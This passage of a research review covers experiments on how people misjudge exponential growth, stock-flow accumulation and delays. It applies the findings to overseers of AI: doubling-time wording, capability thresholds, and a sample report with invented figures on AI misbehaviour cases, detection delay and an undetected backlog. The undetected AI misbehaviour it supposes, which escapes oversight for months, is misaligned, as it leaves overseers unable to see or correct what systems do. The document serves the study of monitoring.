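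| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Linear graphs were better for reading what had already happened, and logarithmic graphs were better for recognising that two countries were on the same path. This explains why Romano and colleagues found such poor understanding among people shown logarithmic graphs, but not why those people also made worse forecasts.

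The direction of the errors may explain that. When the Lithuanian students forecast a number, they guessed too low with the linear graph and too high with the logarithmic one. If logarithmic graphs generally push forecasts up, they should help when people would otherwise guess too low, as Hutzler and colleagues' volunteers did. They should make forecasts worse when growth is slowing and people already guess too high, as Romano and colleagues' linear group did. Hutzler and colleagues also explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers beforehand.

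Logarithmic graphs don't always raise forecasts, however. In the largest study in Ryan and Evers's *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, with 891 people, they raised forecasts for three countries and lowered them for a fourth. The average error was larger with logarithmic graphs for all four. In the paper's two earlier studies, the tests Ryan and Evers had planned in advance found no difference in accuracy.

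A short lesson may help. After two slides of explanation, the share of Lithuanian computer science students who read the logarithmic graph correctly rose from 35% to 89%, while among students of foreign languages it rose from 50% to 58%. With the linear graph, the share of correct answers about which path a country would follow rose from 61% to 93%. But some of the improvement might have come from the extra labels and gridlines on the second set of graphs, or from answering the same questions a second time. Every student got the lesson, so there was no untaught group for comparison.

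Plain numbers are another option. Banerjee and colleagues found that people underestimated growth less when they saw past cases as numbers rather than on a graph. In Banerjee and Majumdar's experiment, however, numerical and graphical feedback worked equally well. A report on a growing quantity could reasonably include a linear graph, a logarithmic graph and a few numbers, with a sentence on what each graph is for.

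### Do better estimates change decisions?

A logarithmic graph might also make people less worried, because a straight line can look less alarming than a curve that rises steeply. Ryan and Evers found that logarithmic graphs lowered people's ratings of growth, danger and the need for government action, but by well under one point on seven-point scales. Their preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that education reduced these effects without eliminating them.

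Romano and colleagues also report that the logarithmic group worried less, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The groups' policy preferences differed detectably only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how worried people were and how well they had understood the graph. The graph could have influenced both, and adjusting for things that a treatment has influenced can create differences that the treatment didn't cause. The unadjusted comparison, which found no detectable difference in policy preferences, is therefore more trustworthy.

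In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) asked 2,500 Canadians whether they supported instructions to stay at home. Support was about the same whether people saw a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. But 54% gave the highest possible rating, so there was little room for a graph to increase support.

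There is somewhat better evidence that help with the calculation changes people's views. In Lammers and colleagues' experiments, both the warning and the steps increased support for social distancing, though both results were fairly close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.019 and 0.024). In the German experiment, help raised support for limits on social contact by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but had no clear effect on support for closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. One clear result out of four is weak evidence by itself, but limiting contact is the measure most obviously connected to how fast a virus spreads.

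Banerjee and Majumdar let participants invest up to 50 cents in a bet on the unnamed country's stock market. Those who got feedback or forecast ranges invested less than those who only predicted in steps. The stakes were real but small. The feedback and forecasts also showed people very large case numbers, which might have made them cautious whether or not they understood growth any better.

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they can't show whether people would still judge growth better a week later. This limitation matters much more for lessons and warnings, which people have to remember, than for wording, because an agency can put the doubling time in every report. The participants were students, volunteers and paid online workers, so we don't know how much experienced officials would benefit, if at all.

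### Wording an AI trend

The format with the best support gives a doubling time and the time gained before some threshold. Applied to the length of task that AI can complete, it might read:

> If task length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach eight times today's level in 12 months. If the doubling time rose to eight months, reaching that level would take 24 months, giving us an extra year to prepare.

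A writer could describe the same slowdown as a fall in yearly growth from 700% to 183%, but few readers would work out from those figures that it delays an eightfold increase by a year. The writer could also list the steps at the faster rate: twice today's level after four months, four times after eight and eight times after 12.

This is an inference from experiments about epidemics and bare numbers. None of them tested such wording on an AI trend.

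Anyone who describes growth by its doubling time has to calculate that time correctly. Schonger and Sele suggest the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. The rule works well for 9% growth, where it gives a doubling time of eight periods. For growth of 150% a year, or 2.5-fold, it gives less than six months, but the correct answer is about nine months. At the growth rates common in AI, it is safer to calculate the doubling time with a spreadsheet.

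The time gained also depends on the threshold chosen, because a higher threshold takes more doublings to reach. In the example above, the slowdown gains four months if the threshold is twice today's task length, 12 months if it is eight times and 24 months if it is 64 times. A writer could therefore make the same policy look weak or strong by changing the threshold. The threshold should be one that matters for the decision, such as the task length at which current methods of checking AI's work would stop being practical.

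A doubling time can also mislead if the growth rate changes. "Doubles every four months" describes past measurements, though it sounds like a fixed property of AI. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months after the first year, task length after two years would be about 23 times today's level, rather than 64 times. If it instead shortened to three months, task length would be 128 times today's level. A careful report would therefore say which period the doubling time comes from and give a range. For example, with doubling times between three and seven months, AI would reach eight times today's task length in nine to 21 months.

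## What helps people judge accumulation and delay?

Efforts to help people judge accumulation range from a warm-up question to a five-month course. Cronin and colleagues found that familiar settings, incentives and telling students which answers were wrong did little to help. Other researchers have tried changing how people approach the problem, letting them practise on a simulator, or teaching them the principle of accumulation.

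### A question beforehand

In *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?*, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015) suspected that people get stock-flow problems wrong because they answer by intuition instead of analysis. In an experiment with 400 people, answering an analytical question just before the department store task raised the chance of a correct answer only marginally. The effect may have been small because many people lack the knowledge of accumulation that thinking harder could bring to mind, as the warm-up experiment by Cronin and colleagues suggests.

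Fischer and Gonzalez (2016), in *Making Sense of Dynamic Systems*, tried to shift people's attention from the parts of a graph to the whole. The idea comes from figures in which many small shapes form a large one, as Fischer (2015) explains in *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity*. Someone who sees the small shapes first may also see only the separate peaks in the department store graph. Among 148 participants, people made fewer mistakes after an exercise that drew their attention to whole figures, and those who naturally looked at the whole figure first also did better. But seeing the whole graph can't be enough, because nearly everyone in the later experiment by Gonzalez and colleagues could compare the areas between the lines, and most still got the department store problem wrong.

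Asking for a forecast may work better. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024), in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, told some participants about two countries that had each vaccinated 2 million of their 10 million people in 20 weeks. Graphs of the total vaccinated showed a flattening curve for one country and either a straight line or a steepening curve for the other. Participants had to say which country would reach 7.5 million first.

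Without help, only about half the participants chose correctly, even though the answers were far apart. If the curves kept their shape, the steepening one would reach 7.5 million in week 31, the straight one in week 75 and the flattening one in week 281.

The researchers randomly assigned 545 people to one of three groups. One group answered the question directly, one first read the totals for week 19 off the graphs, and one first forecast the totals for week 25. Forecasting clearly helped with the vaccination problem. When choosing between the straight and the flattening curve, 84% of the forecasters were right, compared with 52% of those who answered directly. With a similar problem about online videos, the benefit was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.052). Reading values off the graphs made no detectable difference in either problem.

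The forecasts themselves were often poor. Of 42 people who forecast the steepening vaccination curve, only 19 put their answer in the right quarter of the scale. Forecasting seems to have helped by making people think about how fast the curve was rising. In the forecasting group, 63% gave this as the reason for their choice, compared with 46% of those without help, and people who gave this reason were usually right.

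This is a different skill from the one the department store task requires. The graphs already showed the stock and nothing flowed out, so nobody had to work out a stock from its flows. The experiment also doesn't show that forecasting helps with exponential growth. The steepening curve, which Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu call exponential, rises with the cube of the number of weeks, so its percentage growth slows, from 33% in the week after week 10 to 10% in the week after week 30.

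### Practice on a simulator

The Dynamic Climate Change Simulator shows the atmosphere as a tank of carbon dioxide. Users set yearly emissions and absorption, see the level some simulated years later, and try to keep it on a target line. In an early experiment by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who had used the simulator made fewer mistakes when they then sketched emissions and absorption on paper. But the paper problem was the same one they had just practised, so they may have learned its answer without learning how accumulation works.

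In *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, Kumar and Dutt (2018) used one problem for practice and a different one for the test. They ran three experiments with science and engineering students in India, and each comparison group played Tetris for as long as the others used the simulator. The table gives the share of students in each group of 25 or 30 whose sketches violated the conservation of matter, for instance by showing carbon dioxide leveling off while emissions still exceeded absorption.

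| Use of the simulator | Problem on paper | After Tetris | After or with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, about blood glucose and room temperature | Carbon dioxide rises, then levels off | 88% | 24% |
| Two rounds, with carbon dioxide rising | Carbon dioxide falls, then levels off | 76% | 40% |
| One round, with carbon dioxide rising | Carbon dioxide falls, then levels off | 90% | 83% |
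| Open beside the paper | Carbon dioxide falls, then levels off | 90% | 43% |

The first row is the most encouraging, because students who had practised only on glucose and temperature did much better on the climate task. They must have learned something general, though perhaps only that the inflow and outflow lines have to meet. Fischer and Degen found that some people who can say that inflow must equal outflow still draw two parallel lines. For them, the simulator may have corrected a drawing habit.

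A single round made no detectable difference. Two rounds may have worked because of repetition, or because the second posed a different problem. Kumar and Dutt's experiments can't separate these explanations, and with 30 students per group, they could also have missed a modest benefit from one round.

The last row tests the use of a tool and gives little evidence about learning. Students could run the simulator as often as they liked while they sketched, and ran it three times on average. Of the students who had the simulator, 43% still drew something impossible, and those who ran it more often did no better. Overseers could also use a simulator while making their judgments, not only during practice.

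### A course

In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman (2010) tested students in an introductory course at MIT. They had attended eight 80-minute classes, two of them entirely about stocks and flows, read the textbook chapters and done one assignment on the subject. In the ninth class, about 170 students did the sketching task that Cronin and colleagues had given to 282 students on the first day of the same course a year earlier.

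Students who had taken the classes got 25% of their sketches wrong, compared with 46% for the earlier, untaught group. Teaching helped most when the flows rose or fell in a straight line, where errors dropped from 46% to 15%. When the flows curved, 41% of the taught students still drew the stock wrongly, compared with 64% of the untaught students.

Sterman didn't assign students to the two groups at random, but they had similar backgrounds and took the test in the same room with the same teacher. A bigger worry is that students met the problem in a class about stocks and flows, which was a strong hint about how to solve it. Sterman asks whether they would think of the method outside the classroom, without that hint.

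Most of these students had also played the beer distribution game, usually about a year before. Those who had played did no better on the tests than those who hadn't, so running out of beer and then having far too much of it in the game apparently doesn't teach people about accumulation.

Sterman recounts mixed results from earlier studies of teaching. After a 90-minute course by Kainz and Ossimitz, the share of correct answers on a bathtub task rose from 36% to 54%, but only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, and weaker students may have skipped it. Pala and Vennix found that system dynamics students improved more on the department store task than research methods students did. However, the system dynamics students did worse on a manufacturing task after a full semester than before it, and they didn't significantly improve on the carbon dioxide task.

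The best test of teaching comes from the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi, where 90 students applied for a course on modelling social systems and a computer picked 45 at random to take it. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) compared them with the 45 who were not picked. At the start, the two groups did equally badly on the department store task, with fewer than one in five students finding when the store was fullest.

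The course took 42 hours over five months. On eight sketching problems, the taught students got 64% right and the others 27%. On the four problems given halfway through the course, the scores were 48% and 31%. On the four given at the end, they were 80% and 24%. The later problems had more complicated flows, so the wider gap suggests that the second half of the course helped, although those problems may just have suited the taught students better.

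Because students were selected at random, ability or interest is unlikely to explain the difference. Effort could explain it, because students taking the course had more reason to try than those who had been turned away.

### Delay

Showing people the supply line hasn't helped them much with delay. In Sterman's simulated economy, every player could see what was on order, but most gave it little or no weight. Croson and Donohue ran a second experiment in which beer game players could see the stock at every stage of the supply chain. This reduced the swings in orders somewhat, because suppliers could better anticipate what their customers would need, but players still gave too little weight to what they had already ordered.

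A report can give readers a single total for the units in stock and on order. The manager in the earlier example, who wanted 100 units and had 60, ordered another 40 every week for four weeks. If the second week's report had listed "100 units, of which 40 are on their way", the total would have matched the manager's target, with no need for another order. People might still focus on the 60 units on the shelf, so this needs testing.

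Shortening the delay helps even people who never learn to account for it. If the same manager made the same mistake but got deliveries after two weeks instead of four, the stock would end at 140 rather than 220, an overshoot of 40 units instead of 120. Faster measurement and reporting might therefore help overseers of AI more than a lesson about delays would.

### Does the help last?

| Help | Compared with | Problem in the test | Time of the test |
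|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting first | Random groups without help or reading values | Same graphs | At once |
| Two rounds on a simulator | Random groups playing Tetris | New topic or new curve | At once |
| Simulator beside the task | Random group playing Tetris | One climate problem | During use |
| Half-term course at MIT | The previous year's students | New flows | A week after the assignment was due |
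| 42-hour course in India | Applicants rejected at random | New flows | During and at the end of the course |

The evidence in the last column is weak because none of these studies tested people again months later. Other research has the same gap. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of people who built or used such models and found that most measured learning within minutes or hours. Whether that learning lasts or carries over to other problems is largely untested. The review doesn't include the two Indian studies, so the evidence on new problems is a little better than it suggests.

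The review also found no evidence from real organisations that using a model improves decisions. Eight of the studies measured how well people decided, and all eight were laboratory experiments. One researcher coded all the studies, so the exact counts depend on that person's judgment, but coding errors are unlikely to explain the complete lack of evidence from real organisations.

The evidence on C-ROADS, a simulator that calculates how countries' emission pledges would affect the climate, has the same gap. Choudhary and colleagues cite it as a tool that has reduced reliance on the correlation heuristic. O'Neill and colleagues cover three papers on World Climate, a role-play in which people negotiate emission cuts using the simulator. None of the three is among the eight papers that measured decision quality, so they can't show that negotiators who have used C-ROADS reach better agreements.

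Better understanding may not lead to better decisions. A review that O'Neill and colleagues quote concluded that neither people's understanding nor their decision performance could be predicted from the other. Similarly, Strohhecker found a weak link between stock-flow scores and costs in a production game. But experiments by Gary and Wood suggest that people can decide well if they understand a few key feedback loops, without understanding the whole system.

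It is also unclear whether people learn more from building a model or from using an existing one. Only three of the 32 studies involved both. A ministry deciding whether its staff should build a model of AI oversight or use a finished simulator would find almost no evidence to guide it.

### What an overseer's report could show

If training fades, help built into every report has an advantage. The choice of which figures to print can change how readers judge the same situation. Spiller and colleagues showed 401 Americans US jobs data. In 2009 the country was still losing jobs, but fewer each month. Of the people who saw the total number of jobs, 84% said the economy had got worse that year, while 77% of those who saw the monthly changes said it had improved.

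Both groups read their charts correctly, so there may be no neutral way to present such data. An AI company could make the same record look good or bad by choosing whether to publish the number of unresolved incidents or the monthly change in that number.

Printing both the total and its yearly change seems the natural remedy, and Spiller and colleagues tested it with 605 people. In one series, the total was still rising, but by less each year. Participants predicted whether it would be higher a year later.

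| What people saw | Predicted a rise | Predicted a rise, among those who described the data correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 96% | 97% |
| The total and the yearly change | 72% | 68% |
| The yearly change | 15% | 25% |

People who saw both charts made forecasts that fell between those of the groups who saw only one. Because the series were invented, there is no right answer to show whose forecasts were more accurate. But seeing both charts did protect people from the worst effect of seeing only the changes, which was that most expected a rising total to stop rising or fall. Across all the series, people also described the data correctly more often with both charts (54%) than with the changes alone (39%).

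Here is how a quarterly report might apply this to computing power and misbehaviour, with invented figures:

| Line in the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Stock | 12 million chips running |
| Flows this quarter | 3 million installed, 100,000 retired |
| Already under way | 8 million sold and awaiting installation |
| If sales stopped today | Nearly 20 million running in six months |
| Misbehaviour found this month | 60 cases, of which about 5 happened this month |
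| Expected detection delay | 6 months on average |
| Estimated undetected backlog | About 360 cases, if misbehaviour is steady |

The evidence for these lines is uneven. The first two rest on a direct test, at least of people's predictions. The line on what is already under way addresses a well-documented error, but players who could see their supply line mostly ignored it, so the next line states the consequence instead of leaving the reader to work it out. Nobody seems to have tested whether printing a detection delay changes how people read a count of incidents, so the case for including it rests on arithmetic.

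That arithmetic is most useful before an overseer acts. Suppose engineers remove the cause of the misbehaviour in the example. With an average delay of six months, reports should fall from 60 a month to about 36 after three months, 22 after six and 8 after a year. If the repair has failed, they will stay near 60. An overseer who has this forecast on the day of the repair is less likely to panic and order a second one when the monthly count is still 50 one month later.

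The forecast also shows how long to wait before judging the repair. A monthly count that averages 60 reports will often be eight higher or lower by chance alone, so it would take about three months before a single month's count could show whether the repair had worked. If the average were six reports a month, no single month's count could show this for a long time.

One could also borrow from Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu and ask officials to write down their own forecast before they see the calculated one. This takes only a minute, but the study's participants got better at choosing between two curves, which is quite different from judging a repair, so it may not help officials.

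The report would need to estimate the delay, which is hard because the cases with the longest delays are still undiscovered. A range is better than a single figure. If the average delay might be anywhere from three to 12 months, the backlog in the example could be anywhere from 180 to 720 cases.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

An organisation can decide in advance what figure will trigger what action, instead of trying to improve people's judgment of each new figure. For example, a laboratory might promise to add safeguards once a model passes a certain test. The decision then depends on a calculation that people had time to do with a spreadsheet, rather than on how alarming the latest chart looks.

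To set the threshold, one has to allow for growth during the delay. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate:

threshold = level at which the response must be ready ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to set up a new review process and wants it in place by the time AI can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. If task length doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold while the regulator prepares, so the regulator has to start when AI can do five-hour tasks. If task length doubles every seven months, the regulator can wait until AI can do 12-hour tasks. If it waits until then but task length doubles every four months, AI will reach 40-hour tasks about five months before the process is ready. At that same faster rate, a regulator that waits until AI can do 40-hour tasks will have its process ready when AI can do 320-hour tasks.

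The delay has to include the time it takes to measure a model and publish the result. Capability can also jump, as it did when a single model doubled METR's record for task length. A prudent regulator would therefore set the threshold at least one doubling lower than the formula gives.

Thresholds can backfire if they use the wrong quantity. In the earlier example, faster detection doubled the number of reports and slower detection halved it, even though misbehaviour stayed at 100 cases a month. A rule that halted a system at 150 reports a month would penalise a company for speeding up detection but not for letting it slow down. The share of misbehaviour in a random sample of this month's activity would be a safer trigger, as long as checkers can recognise misbehaviour.

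The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that fixed rules beat judgment in tasks like these. In the beer game, a team that ordered enough each week to bring its stock plus goods on order up to a fixed total would have spent about a tenth of what the average team did. But in Strohhecker's production game, more than half the students did better than the rule of making exactly what customers had just ordered.

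Both results come from calculations of what a rule would have achieved, so they don't show that people would have followed it. A manager with an empty shelf and angry customers may well abandon a rule to order nothing, and a laboratory about to release its best model has stronger reasons to reconsider its rule. A rule might be harder to abandon if the laboratory commits to it publicly or has an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

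Even with a threshold fixed in advance, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had such an early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR's review left open whether the company's July 2026 models had passed it.
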